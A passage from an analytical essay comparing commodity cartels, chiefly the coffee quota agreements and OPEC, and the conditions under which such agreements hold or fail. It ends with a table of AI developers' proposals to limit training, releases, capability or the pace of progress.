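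By the 1980s the market outside the quotas included the Soviet Union, most of Eastern Europe and nearly all developing countries. Akiyama and Varangis put the importing members' share of world purchases at 85 to 90 per cent. Exporters shipped 62.5 million 60-kilogram bags to member countries in 1986, which implies that non-members bought roughly 7 to 11 million.

An exporter that had filled its quota could either store the rest of its crop or sell it to non-members for whatever they would pay. Some reportedly gave discounts of up to 50 per cent. Akiyama and Varangis warn that no consistent price data exist for these sales, many of which were barter deals. They assumed an average discount of 30 per cent in their calculations. The 1976 agreement (Tractatenblad, 1976) barred exporting members from adopting government measures that would give non-members better terms. The Organization tried to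 penalise the discounts, with little success.

Discounts also made smuggling worthwhile. Let P be the price in member countries, d the discount to non-members and r the chance that customs officers stop a shipment. A trader who buys coffee outside the quota system and sends it to a member country on false papers expects to earn

(1 − r)P − (1 − d)P = (d − r)P

before shipping costs, if coffee that customs officers stop is a total loss. Suppose that P is 120 cents a pound and customs officers stop a quarter of such shipments. A discount of 50 per cent gives the trader 30 cents a pound, but a discount of 30 per cent gives only 6, which freight and forged papers could easily use up. Customs checks were therefore under most strain when exporters had large surpluses to unload.

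### Dividing the quota

Negotiators settled the first national quotas at about 5.30 in the morning on 24 August 1962, after the talks had nearly collapsed. They started with each country's average exportable production (its crop minus domestic consumption) over either two or four recent seasons, whichever the country chose. They then cut that figure by a percentage, generally a larger one for bigger producers, and made further adjustments for countries that had special problems or whose delegates kept pressing. The quotas added up to more than the world was expected to buy, so the agreement limited first-year exports to 99 per cent of the quota total.

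The shares then stayed fixed for three years. African producers, whose sales were growing, had wanted shares that followed demand, but the Latin Americans wanted to protect their position and mostly got their way. A fixed share soon constrains a growing producer. If a producer can sell its whole crop to members at the start, but its harvest rises by 10 per cent a year and the total quota by 3 per cent, then after three years 18 per cent of its crop will exceed its quota.

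Later revisions were decided by majority rule, according to Bates and Lien's *Political Power in the International Coffee Organization*, so a country that wanted a larger share needed support from others that might lose by it. Quotas were also set by country rather than by type of coffee. When roasters wanted more mild arabica, the countries that grew it could not ship beyond their quotas, while other countries kept shares that reflected older tastes. The German coffee trader Bernhard Rothfos concluded in July 1989 that the agreement had failed because it could not adapt to changes in the market, according to Global Coffee Report's *Information central*.

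Governments also had to decide who at home would bear the cost of exporting less. Bates describes three methods. African governments often taxed exports, which took money from growers. Brazil at one time bought and stored the surplus, which transferred money to growers. Kenya tried licensing production, which protected established growers from new ones. Disputes over such choices often delayed the adoption of export limits.

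### Frost, drought and suspension

Quotas lapsed in 1973 when exporters and importers could not agree on prices and quantities. They were still not in force in 1975, when frost in Brazil caused a price spike that *A Brief History of Coffee Price Volatility in the Modern Era* (Daily Coffee News, 2014) calls the most dramatic of modern times. Members responded by adopting a provision that let them suspend quotas when the price moved too far. They brought quotas back in October 1980, after several years of falling prices.

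Akiyama and Varangis used a model of 31 producing countries and regions to estimate what would have happened without quotas. They found that the price would have varied more than twice as much between 1981 and 1985, and that exporters would have held 22 million bags in stock at the end of 1985 instead of 33 million. When drought damaged the Brazilian crop and the members suspended quotas in February 1986, exporters released the coffee they had been holding back. Without that coffee, they estimated, the 1986 price would have been 24 per cent higher.

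Suspending quotas dealt with the danger that Rotemberg and Saloner saw in booms, since members had no quota to break when high prices would most tempt them to break it. However, members had to agree on quotas again when prices fell. The first attempt failed in March 1987. By then the Organization's average price had dropped to about 115 cents a pound, below the former target of 120 to 140, according to a Reuters report reproduced on MetaCPAN. Arabica in New York fell from more than $1.20 a pound to $1.04 in a day, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Coffee prices again tumbled on world markets* (1987). Quotas did not return until October, 20 months after the suspension.

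### The breakdown of July 1989

The agreement was due to expire that September. Negotiators had spent more than a year trying to settle a dispute between Brazil and the United States. The central issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact*, was cheap sales to non-members. Final talks in London failed in early July, and the quotas ended.

Akiyama and Varangis had predicted in February that without quotas the price in 1990 would be 35 per cent lower, because exporters would sell their accumulated stocks. They expected the price to return almost to the quota level by 2000, because growers would respond to low prices by producing less. Prices did fall steeply, and in 1992 they reached their lowest level in twenty years (Foli, 2015, *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*).

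Some accounts attribute the breakdown to a loss of American interest as the Cold War eased, but the evidence is mixed. The timing fits, and by the 1980s the agreement was awkward for Washington because American roasters paid the full price while Soviet buyers could get a discount. However, the quotas had also lapsed in 1973, when the Cold War was far from over, and President Bush committed himself to reviving the agreement after the 1989 breakdown, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Bush's Pitch to Ease Coffee Nerves*. The editorial blamed the collapse on rigid quotas.

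The case for quarrels over shares is stronger. Akiyama and Varangis forecast each exporter's revenue from 1990 to 2000 with and without quotas, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| Exporter | With quotas | Without quotas | Change if quotas ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 24.1 | 22.4 | −7% |
| Colombia | 14.8 | 13.3 | −10% |
| El Salvador | 3.0 | 2.4 | −20% |
| Costa Rica | 2.5 | 2.8 | +14% |
| Indonesia | 4.6 | 6.5 | +39% |
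| All exporters | 85.2 | 82.5 | −3% |

Low-cost producers such as Indonesia could make up for a lower price by selling much more. Brazil and Colombia already exported so much that selling more would mainly have lowered the price they received, and El Salvador's costs were too high for it to expand. On these figures, the quotas were worth $3.2 billion to Brazil and Colombia together and cost Indonesia $1.8 billion. The two largest exporters could in principle have given up enough of their quotas to satisfy Indonesia and still have gained.

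But quarrels over shares had also nearly wrecked the 1962 conference, and the American government then wanted an agreement badly enough to keep pressing for one. By 1989 it was no longer willing to renew the old terms. The quotas themselves probably contributed as much to its loss of interest as the end of the Cold War did, because they held back the coffee that roasters wanted and led exporters to sell surpluses cheaply elsewhere. Later coffee agreements kept the Organization but did not restore export quotas.

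## OPEC and its partners since 1982

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is the best-known production cartel, and people sometimes call a coordinated AI slowdown an "AI OPEC". Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded it in Baghdad in 1960. It adopted its first formal quotas in 1982, ten years after its forerunner, Texas, stopped restricting output. Since 2016 it has coordinated production with Russia and other exporters in a wider alliance called OPEC+. Unlike the coffee exporters, OPEC has never had customs officers in the buying countries to help enforce its quotas.

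### Why governments can do what companies cannot

If American oil companies agreed to limit output, their executives could go to prison. In 1978 a trade union, the International Association of Machinists, sued OPEC and its members for doing the same thing. A federal court dismissed the case the next year. It held that a government's decision about how fast to extract its country's oil is a sovereign act, not a commercial one, and that American law protects foreign governments from lawsuits over sovereign acts. In 1981 an appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, the act of state doctrine, under which American judges decline to rule on what foreign governments do in their own territory.

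Members of Congress have tried since 2000 to remove both defences through "NOPEC" bills, which would let the attorney general sue OPEC's members for restricting output. The House passed one in 2007, and a Senate committee approved another in 2022. After OPEC+ announced a large cut that October, lawmakers again proposed to allow price-fixing lawsuits and to end arms sales to Saudi Arabia (Cato Institute, 2023). None of these bills became law. Opponents, including American oil companies, warned that other countries might retaliate by removing the United States' immunity.

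OPEC has no enforcer because its members are sovereign states. It can't fine a member, seize its oil or send inspectors into its fields without permission. Gulf governments can order their state companies to produce less, but Kazakhstan, an OPEC+ member, has less control over output because foreign companies operate its largest fields under long contracts.

### Setting and measuring quotas

Ministers set quotas by unanimous agreement. They usually start from a baseline for each country and subtract a percentage cut, as the European Community did with steel. If the cut is 20 per cent, a country that persuades its partners to raise its baseline by 500,000 barrels a day gains 400,000 barrels a day of quota.

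A country that exceeds its quota has a reason to understate its output. In the mid-1980s OPEC hired a Dutch accounting firm to audit production, but members did not give it full access. OPEC now averages estimates from "secondary sources", which are trade publications and consultancies such as Argus Media. These firms track tankers and question refiners, traders and port agents. OPEC publishes the averages every month, so overproduction is detected within weeks.

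The estimates can still differ widely. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left OPEC in May 2026, and in September it produced 3.917 million barrels a day according to the secondary sources. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reports that this was 470,000 more than its old quota, but that the International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing governments, estimated 4.4 million. The gap between the two estimates was larger than the gap between the lower one and the quota. The UAE's state oil company disputed the data without offering its own. Outside monitoring this imprecise will expose a country that overproduces heavily for months, but small excesses can fall within the margin of error.

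Baselines cause more trouble because the figures behind them are harder to check. In the 1980s, members wanted their oil reserves to count when ministers divided total production into quotas. Kuwait raised its official reserves from 67 billion barrels to 93 billion in 1984, the UAE roughly tripled its figure in 1986, and Iraq went from 72 billion to 100 billion in 1987. No discoveries of that size explain the increases. Some of the revisions may have been honest, since the foreign companies that once ran the fields had reported cautiously, but no outsider audited the new numbers.

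Production capacity is easier to verify than reserves, though the only conclusive test is to run every well at full rate for months, which would flood the market. On 30 November 2025, OPEC+ ministers agreed to have consultants assess each country's maximum sustainable capacity. MEES (2025), an oil newsletter, called the agreement historic because the assessments would inform baselines from January 2027. An American firm was to assess most members, and a non-American firm was to assess Russia and Venezuela, which were under sanctions. Argus reported that for Iran, OPEC would use average output in August, September and October 2026. This gave Iran a reason to pump as much as it could in those three months, but it also meant that Iran could receive a low baseline if war held its production down.

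### Saudi Arabia stops defending the price, 1985 to 1986

High prices in the 1970s had encouraged drilling in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico and taught consumers to use less oil. In March 1983 OPEC lowered its official price from $34 a barrel to $29 and set a ceiling of 17.5 million barrels a day. Every member except Saudi Arabia received a fixed quota. Saudi Arabia became the swing producer and supplied whatever was left:

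Saudi output = demand for OPEC oil at the official price − output of the other members.

Each barrel that another member produced above its quota displaced a barrel of Saudi oil, as did each barrel that Britain or Norway added. Other members also offered hidden discounts through barter deals and easy credit, while Saudi Arabia kept to the official price. Saudi output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 2.3 million in August 1985, less than Britain was pumping from the North Sea. At official prices, the daily value of Saudi oil fell from over $300 million to about $65 million.

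A swing producer makes cheating more profitable. In the four-firm market, a firm that raises its output from 10 units to 15 normally pushes the price down to 55 and earns 525. If a swing producer cuts its output to 5 to compensate, the price stays at 60, and the cheat earns 600 while the swing producer earns only 200.

Saudi Arabia was also becoming too small to hold up the price alone. Its share of world output fell from about 17 per cent in 1981 to about 6 per cent in 1985. Suppose that when the price rises by 1 per cent, buyers purchase 0.1 per cent less and other producers pump 0.1 per cent more. By the formula used earlier for rubber, a producer with 17 per cent of the market must cut its sales by about 1.1 per cent to raise the price by 1 per cent, while a producer with 6 per cent must cut them by 3.2 per cent.

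In June 1985 King Fahd warned OPEC's other members that Saudi Arabia would not keep holding down its own output so that they could sell more. That September it began to sell oil under "netback" contracts. The refiner paid the market value of the gasoline and other products it made from the crude, minus refining and transport costs and an agreed profit. The guaranteed profit encouraged refiners to buy more, and the price of crude fell automatically when those products got cheaper. Other exporters copied the contracts to keep their customers.

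The price of American crude fell from nearly $32 a barrel in November 1985 to about $10 the following spring. Saudi output averaged roughly 5 million barrels a day in 1986, up from 3.4 million, but the lower price more than offset the revenue from the extra barrels. In August 1986 the members agreed to return to quotas temporarily, and in December they set a ceiling of 15.8 million barrels a day and a target price of $18. This time Saudi Arabia accepted a fixed quota, as the other members did.

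Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, Saudi Arabia knew who had been cheating. But it could not punish the cheaters without also punishing everyone else, itself included, because all exporters sell at the world price. Its own losses may explain why it tolerates so much cheating. A statistical study by the economist Dibooglu and a co-author found that Saudi Arabia overproduces in response only when other members cheat on a large scale.

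### The price war of 2020

The next open price war began in March 2020, after Russia refused to cut output further. As the coronavirus pandemic spread, OPEC had proposed on 6 March that the alliance remove another 1.5 million barrels a day from the market. Russia objected partly because earlier cuts had helped American shale producers, who were outside the agreement. Within two days Saudi Arabia had slashed its export prices, and it soon announced that it would supply 12.3 million barrels a day in April. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell by 24 per cent on 9 March.

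On 12 April 2020, after President Trump pressed Saudi Arabia and Russia to settle, OPEC+ agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day in May and June, about a tenth of world supply and the largest joint cut ever made. Saudi Arabia and Russia each accepted a 23 per cent reduction from a baseline of 11 million barrels a day. Mexico held out until the others let it cut 100,000 barrels a day instead of 400,000. Even so, demand had fallen so far that traders due to receive oil had nowhere to store it, and an American futures contract closed at minus $37.63 on 20 April.

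The 1986 price war took most of a year to bring members back to quotas, while the 2020 war lasted five weeks. Saudi Arabia had much less idle capacity to bring into use in 2020 than in 1985, but the pandemic caused most of the fall in price and would have forced producers to shut wells anyway. The speed of the 2020 settlement is therefore weak evidence of how well price wars work as punishment. In both settlements, Saudi Arabia agreed to limit its output only when the others did.

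Saudi Arabia has not always kept to that rule. It cut an extra million barrels a day on its own in early 2021 and again from July 2023, when its partners were unwilling or unable to cut more.

### Whether the quotas restrict output

The political scientist Jeff Colgan doubts that OPEC's quotas have much effect. His 2014 article *The Emperor Has No Clothes* used four tests and found little or no effect on members' production. In his summary of the tests for the website Good Authority, he reasoned that if OPEC were a cartel, a country's output should slow after it joins, members should usually keep to their quotas, output should change after quotas change, and members should produce less than similar countries outside. He found none of this, and members exceeded their quotas 96 per cent of the time. Colgan concluded that OPEC's reputation as a cartel is a "rational myth", which survives because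 governments gain politically from belonging to an organization that others believe is powerful.

The 96 per cent figure counts how often members exceeded their quotas, not by how much, so it is less damaging than it looks. If the four firms set quotas of 10 units and each produced 13, all of them would always be in violation, but they would still keep three quarters of the gain from full restriction. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that ministers may set quotas low because they expect cheating, and that Colgan himself considered quota compliance a weak test. Levi also objected to the test of new members, because countries may join OPEC just when their output is about to grow, so steady growth after joining could still reflect restraint. He gave more weight to the finding that output did not follow changes in quotas.

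In Levi and Colgan's exchange *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan said his claim was that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel. There is fairly strong evidence, however, that one or two members could be holding back production for their own reasons. The economists John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker studied data on world oil production from 1970 to 2014, the trade magazine Site Selection reported. Gulf states left very cheap oil in the ground while companies elsewhere drilled expensive wells, whereas producers in a competitive market would have extracted the cheapest oil first. The economists estimated that producing oil in the wrong order cost $744 billion over the period, and they attributed between 14 and 22 per cent of this to market power.

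Saudi Arabia also pays to maintain wells it leaves idle, which a producer with no interest in the world price would be unlikely to do. Pierru, Smith and Zamrik estimated in 2018 that OPEC's use of such spare capacity had reduced swings in the oil price, perhaps by as much as half.

By contrast, the Cato Institute found that from 1993 to 2022, output in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE was usually about as volatile as output in the United States, where no one coordinates production. Libecap used a similar comparison to show that Texas was not a swing producer. But the Cato comparison omits the years before 1986, when Saudi output swung most, and doesn't account for timing. American output moved with hurricanes and the shale boom, whereas a swing producer cuts when the market is oversupplied, as Saudi Arabia did in 2020.

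Colgan's results and the evidence of market power are compatible if a few Gulf states, above all Saudi Arabia, do most of the restricting. The other members' quotas then serve mainly to persuade Saudi Arabia that it is not acting alone.

### Repaying past overproduction

Since June 2020, OPEC+ has asked members that exceed their quotas to compensate by producing less than their quotas later. A member's compensation plan sets out how much it will cut in each coming month.

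In the four-firm market, a firm that produces 25 units for one period gains 225, and each of the others loses 150. If it then repays the extra 15 units by producing 7 units instead of 10 for the next five periods, the price rises to 63 and each of the others gains 30 a period, recovering exactly 150. The cheat loses 99 a period, or 495 in all. Compensation therefore works better than a price war if the firm actually repays, because the cheat loses more than it gained and the others recover their losses.

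However, a firm that exceeded its limit of 10 units now has a limit of 7. It could earn 324 more in a single period by breaking its promise again, compared with 225 the first time, and OPEC+ cannot force its members to compensate for overproduction. Iraq and Kazakhstan have repeatedly submitted compensation plans and then fallen behind. In early 2025 Kazakhstan was producing about 1.8 million barrels a day against a quota of less than 1.5 million, after an American-led group expanded its Tengiz field. Its energy minister said that national interests came first. In November 2025 ministers stressed the "critical importance" of compensation, and they used the same phrase in June 2026, according to the statement reproduced in Al Riyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*.

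### Departures and the dispute over capacity

A member that dislikes its quota can also leave. Qatar left in 2019, Ecuador in 2020, and Angola in 2024 after a quarrel over its quota. The UAE's departure on 1 May 2026, after 59 years, was much more serious. IntelliNews' *UAE withdraws from OPEC following years of frustration* (2026) reports that the country had spent heavily on new capacity that its quota prevented it from using. Its departure could reduce OPEC's share of global crude output from 35% to 31%, according to American government figures cited in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). The UAE was also one of the few members besides Saudi Arabia with meaningful spare capacity, an analyst told DW, so Saudi Arabia now has less help in adjusting supply.

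The UAE's output in September was 15 per cent higher than in February, but leaving OPEC may not be the main reason. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the war disrupted tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. One analyst quoted by MarineLink attributed the increase to the UAE's willingness to take risks to restart exports sooner than its neighbors. Most Gulf members were still pumping well below their targets in November, according to MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026), so the war was limiting their output more than quotas were.

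Meanwhile OPEC+ had been relaxing its cuts. In August seven leading members approved the last step in reversing a voluntary cut of 1.65 million barrels a day that dated from April 2023 (Haidar, 2026, *Kazakhstan OPEC+ Oil Production Target Rises After Output Agreement*). They held their targets steady from September. The alliance's targets also reflect a separate cut of 2 million barrels a day agreed in October 2022. Brent stood at $90.84 a barrel on 27 November, having ranged between $72 and $114 since the war began (Associated Press, 2026, *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets*).

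Even with prices that high and quotas barely binding, members had reason to dispute the baselines under discussion, which would also apply after the war, when exports recover and quotas may bind again. The consultants assessed Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq considered this too low and held up the review at the ministers' meeting on 29 November. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reported that Kazakhstan had also disputed its figure, though *Kazakhstan and Six OPEC+ Countries Reaffirm Commitment to Oil Market Stability* (Kemelova, 2026) quotes a Kazakh official denying it. The consultants had been hired so that ministers would not have to argue over capacity, but the countries they assessed still had to agree to their findings.

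The next day a senior Iraqi official told Reuters that Iraq was leaning toward suspending its membership, according to Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026). Lee's *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (2026) reported that Iraq's oil ministry then denied any such plan and called the disagreement purely technical. Delegates expected existing targets to continue through March 2027. Countries that dispute their assessments have until the end of that month to talk to the consultants, and ministers plan to set new targets in June.

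## Which conditions separated the agreements that held from those that failed

OPEC has set quotas, with interruptions, for 44 years, even though it cannot fine its members and most of the world's oil comes from countries outside it. The European steel quotas, which had inspectors and heavy fines, lasted less than eight years. How long an agreement lasted is therefore not enough to show how well it was designed. A fair comparison also has to cover how members could cheat, which producers stayed outside, and what happened when the market changed. The membership figures for coffee and OPEC, and OPEC's share of output in 1983, come from the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025), which reviews a century of commodity agreements.

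| Regime and years | Legal basis | Limit on | Parties | Detection | Penalty | Outsiders' share | Testing shock | Cause of end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and the Oil Compact, 1935–72 | State laws, Connally Act | Output per well | Six states at first | Tenders, refinery records | Seizure, fines, jail | Imports 2% of US output (1937), 11% (1955) | Illinois oil boom, 1937–39 | No spare capacity left |
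| US industry codes, 1933–35 | Federal law | Prices, wages, hours, sometimes output | Hundreds of industries | Complaints, filed prices | Loss of emblem, rare prosecution | None in law | Unpunished violations, 1933–34 | Court ruling after wide evasion |
| European steel, 1980–88 | Treaty | Tonnes produced and sold | A few hundred firms at most | Reports, plant inspections | Fine per tonne | Imports, under negotiated limits | Slump, Klöckner's defiance | Demand recovered |
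| Stevenson rubber scheme, 1922–28 | Colonial law | Exports per estate | Two colonies | Export coupons | Prohibitive duty | 26% (1922), 43% (1927) | Boom of 1925 | Lost market share |
| International rubber agreement, 1934–42 | Treaty | Exports, new planting | Five governments | Export records | Left to each territory | Under 10% | Price swings, 1937–38 | Japanese conquest |
| Tin agreements, 1956–85 | Treaty | Exports, with a buffer stock | 22 governments (1985) | Export figures, which missed smuggling | None at buyers' borders | About 10% (1956), Brazil alone over 10% (1984) | Recession, then a stronger pound | Buffer stock ran out of money |
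| Coffee agreements, 1963–89, with gaps | Treaty | Exports to members | 42 producers, 7 major consumers (1962) | Certificates and stamps | Customs refusal | Under 5% of exports (1980s) | Frost of 1975, drought before 1986 | Dispute over shares and cheap sales |
| OPEC quotas, since 1982 | Agreement between states | Output | 12 members (2025) | Outside estimates | No fines; price wars, promised repayment | Over 70% (1983) | Glut of 1985–86, pandemic of 2020 | Still in force |

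### Lasting and working

An agreement can raise prices sharply and still fail early. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a review of cartel research by Levenstein and Suslow, describes the economist James Griffin's study of 54 international cartels. The British rubber scheme of the 1920s had the highest markup, 400 per cent compared with an average of 45 per cent. Britain abandoned the scheme after six years because producers outside it had taken so much of the market.

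Other agreements may last because they barely restrict anyone. *When Are Cartels Stable Contracts?* (Dick 1996) examined export cartels that American companies formed between 1918 and 1965 under an exemption from antitrust law. The median lifespan was about 4.5 years for cartels that sold through a common agency and 7.4 years for those whose members shipped separately. This is odd, because a common agency leaves members little chance to cut prices secretly, and Dick's analysis did associate agencies with a lower risk of failure. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that the cartels without agencies were not really fixing prices, in which case their members had no agreed price to undercut.

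An organization can also keep operating after its supply controls end. The international coffee and cocoa bodies stopped managing supply decades ago but still provide expertise and a forum for producers and consumers, according to the World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets*.

Some agreements ended quickly because they had achieved their purpose. The tin producers' Bandoeng Pool of 1921 sold off stocks left over from the First World War and dissolved in 1924. A copper cartel did the same between 1918 and 1924. The World Bank counts both as successes. Each had a fixed surplus to clear, so its members did not have to hold back new producers indefinitely.

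The postwar commodity agreements aimed mainly to steady prices, and their record at that is mixed. The World Bank found that, while agreements were in force, prices varied less for tin and wheat, more for sugar, and about the same for coffee, cocoa and natural rubber. But years with and without an agreement also differed in weather, wars and recessions. In Akiyama and Varangis's model of the coffee market, which avoids this problem, the quotas did make prices steadier.

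### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow found that average cartel lifespans ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across samples of 23 to 1,348 cartels. These averages combine cartels that collapsed within a year with others that lasted five to ten years or even decades.

Legal status alone seems to make little difference to how long a cartel lasts. Dick's legal export cartels had a median life of 5.3 years, and 42 illegal international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s lasted an average of 5.4 years. Forty Japanese export cartels with active government support lasted an average of 10 years. The industries differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the American codes, which were legal but poorly enforced.

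None of these samples is random. Prosecutors chose some of the cases, and historians, who favor industries with a long or eventful past, chose others. Attempts that failed immediately may leave no record. The 50 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's own set of case studies lasted 14 years on average, with a median of six.

The average duration of agreements also depends on which ones are counted. The 71 legal interwar contracts in Suslow (2005), *Cartel contract duration*, lasted 8.3 years on average. The 28 that the Second World War did not cut short averaged only 3.7 years, because excluding agreements still in force in 1939 removes many of the most durable ones.

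Finland provides a more representative sample, because its cartels were legal and had no need to hide. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) used a government register of 135 nationwide cartels to study 193 manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990. The register did not follow cartels every year, so for about four fifths of the observations it was unknown whether the industry had one. The study therefore used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that can estimate how often cartels formed and ended from this incomplete record. An existing cartel had an estimated 88 per cent chance, on average, of surviving another year.

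If the yearly chance of survival is a constant h, a cartel's expected life is

1/(1 − h) years,

or a little over eight years when h is 0.88. The researchers put it at 8.5. About 28 per cent of such cartels would last a decade.

In the four-firm market, compliance is more profitable than cheating if δ^k is at least 0.61, where k is the detection lag in years. With interest at 5 per cent a year and the Finnish survival rate of 88 per cent, δ is 0.88/1.05, or 0.84, so cheating is profitable only if it goes unpunished for more than about 2.8 years. If members give the agreement an even chance of surviving each year, that threshold falls to eight months.

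Most of the Finnish cartels wrote little policing into their contracts. Of the 71 for which the researchers had details, 30 per cent had clauses on monitoring and 18 per cent had clauses on fines. *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2019) looked at 898 contracts and found that those with quotas had more governance clauses. Many of the manufacturing cartels divided the market by territory or product instead of setting quotas, perhaps because a sale in the wrong territory is easier to notice than a few extra tonnes.

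These samples are an imperfect guide to cartels that governments organize. Levenstein and Suslow left out state-run cartels such as OPEC because governments have political as well as commercial aims and enforce agreements differently. Governments also tend to step in when an industry is already in trouble, as oil, rubber and steel were, so some of their agreements might have struggled under any rules.

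### What brings them down

Levenstein and Suslow compared four samples of international cartels, in which cheating and disagreement together contributed to between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns. In their case studies, which separate the two, only three of the 50 cartels ended because of cheating. New producers caused just over a third of the failures, bargaining problems about a quarter, war 15 per cent and legal action a little over 10 per cent. Among the eight regimes in the table, only the American codes failed mainly because of cheating.

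Policing still matters, even if cheating seldom causes cartels to fail. Levenstein and Suslow argue that successful cartels invest so much in monitoring that cheating becomes a secondary problem, and that those that never solve it often never get properly started.

### Testing the conditions against the cases

Detecting cheating was not enough. Texas in the early 1930s and OPEC knew about overproduction but could not reliably punish it. The steel regime could, and it survived Klöckner's defiance. In Suslow's sample, contracts that provided for penalties lasted longer. But *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow 2010) found that cartels that actually have to punish are not stable, so penalties seem to work best as a credible threat.

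The Stevenson rubber scheme was policed, but it still failed because of competition from Dutch producers, who were outside it. The later rubber agreement included the Dutch and held until the Second World War. Comparing the two is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of including more producers, because the crop and many of the territories were the same. But membership was not the only difference, since the later agreement also restricted new planting and began in a depression.

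The World Bank puts members' average share of production in the postwar agreements at about 65 per cent, excluding wheat, where it was only 20. Under the formula used for rubber, if buyers purchase 0.4 per cent less when the price rises by 1 per cent, members with 65 per cent of output stop gaining revenue from restriction once outsiders respond to the same rise by increasing their output by more than about 0.7 per cent. The sugar agreement suffered from such competition. The European Community, which had not joined, became the largest net exporter by 1978, and the agreement ended in 1984. Dick also found that longer-lived export cartels covered more of their industry and often had side agreements with foreign competitors.

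Two regimes with almost complete coverage, the American codes and the coffee agreements, failed anyway. Little coffee came from outside the agreement, and Viet Nam's largest expansion came in the 1990s, after the quotas had ended, so the World Bank's explanation that Viet Nam's rise ended them doesn't fit well. OPEC, by contrast, has survived with about a third of world output, partly because a few Gulf members hold so much oil that is cheap to produce. How much outsiders could add matters more than how much they currently produce. OPEC let prices fall after 2014 to undercut American shale producers, but the shale producers' costs fell too, and in 2016 OPEC had to recruit Russia and other exporters as partners.

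The number of members mattered less than theory suggests. In Richard Posner's study of American price-fixing cases, 52 per cent of cartels with ten or fewer firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of larger ones. Levenstein and Suslow note that large groups usually relied on a trade association. Agreeing on shares can be harder than organizing many members. Dozens of governments ran the coffee certificate system together but could not settle who should sell less. A strong enforcer can sometimes impose shares that a member rejects, as the European Commission did with Klöckner. But a voluntary agreement has to offer each important member more than it would earn if the agreement ended, which the coffee quotas did not do for Indonesia.

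Sudden changes in demand were a more serious threat. Suslow found that uncertainty about demand affected how long a cartel lasted more than its organization or industry structure did. According to Levenstein and Suslow, a plan for handling changes in demand lowers the risk of a breakup. But a bad rule can make a shock worse. The Stevenson formula released rubber too slowly in 1925. The natural rubber agreement of 1979 tied its prices to the currencies of Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. When those currencies fell in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the local price of rubber rose and the rules triggered sales from the buffer stock, even though demand was weak. The agreement collapsed in 1999.

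OPEC has no legal clause on how to intervene in the market, and the World Economic Forum (2015) considers this an advantage because it lets OPEC respond flexibly. The case for giving someone the power to act quickly is therefore stronger than the case for a fixed formula.

Governments themselves can lose interest in enforcement, as Washington did with the coffee quotas. Gilbert's *International commodity control* describes a broader shift in development policy toward efficiency and marketing, which fitted poorly with central boards and quotas. His *International Commodity Agreements* (1996) is subtitled "An obituary notice". OPEC is again an exception because it has no public authority above its members, though Saudi Arabia's own stake in the oil price has partly made up for that.

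Eight cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes. Seven conditions, each either met or not, give 128 possible combinations, and in practice the conditions tend to be met or missed together. The steel regime, for example, met most of them, while the industry codes met few. The cases are also not independent. The rubber producers of 1934 had watched the Stevenson scheme fail, and Venezuela proposed in 1960 that OPEC copy the Texas Railroad Commission. OPEC's survival also shows that an agreement can last without meeting every condition, so the list is better for finding an agreement's weaknesses than for predicting how long it will last.

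### Seven conditions to check

1. The limit applies to an observable quantity. Two inspectors using records that the member does not control should reach the same figure, with an error smaller than any excess worth producing.
2. The detection lag is short. The other members or the regulator can respond before a cheat has gained more than it stands to lose, given how long members expect the agreement to last.
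3. The penalty exceeds the gain. The fine or other loss, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, is larger than the profit from cheating, even in a boom, and the enforcer can impose it without another body's consent.
4. The agreement covers the capable producers. No outsider could replace a large part of what members hold back within the agreement's intended life.
5. Members accept the division of quotas. Each one whose departure would matter expects to do better inside the agreement than if it collapsed, and there is a working procedure for revising shares.
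6. There is a rule for shocks. It names who may loosen, tighten or suspend the limits, how quickly they can act, and how the limits return afterwards.
7. A public authority has its own lasting interest in enforcement. It would lose money, security or political support if the agreement failed, and would still do so after the original crisis had passed.

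## What AI developers have proposed to limit

Most of the agreements compared above limited something officials could count, such as barrels of oil, tonnes of steel or bags of coffee. AI developers have not yet agreed on what to count. Since 2023 they and others have proposed four kinds of limit. A limit on training restricts which models a company may build or how much compute it may use. A limit on releases lets a company build a model but restricts when the company may offer it to customers. A limit on capability sets a level that no model may pass until its developer has shown adequate safeguards. A limit on the rate of progress restricts how quickly new models may improve on old ones.

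| Proposal | What it limits | Whom it binds | When it starts | When it ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4's level | All AI laboratories | At once | After six months or more | Companies, or governments if they refuse |
| Evaluation-based pausing, September 2023 | Training, release and publication | Frontier developers | When a model fails a danger test | When developers meet safety thresholds | Developers, an auditor or a regulator |
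| Anthropic's essay and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, June and July 2026 | Nothing yet | No one yet | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Rate of progress | Companies in democracies, then other countries | Unspecified | Unspecified | Companies and governments |
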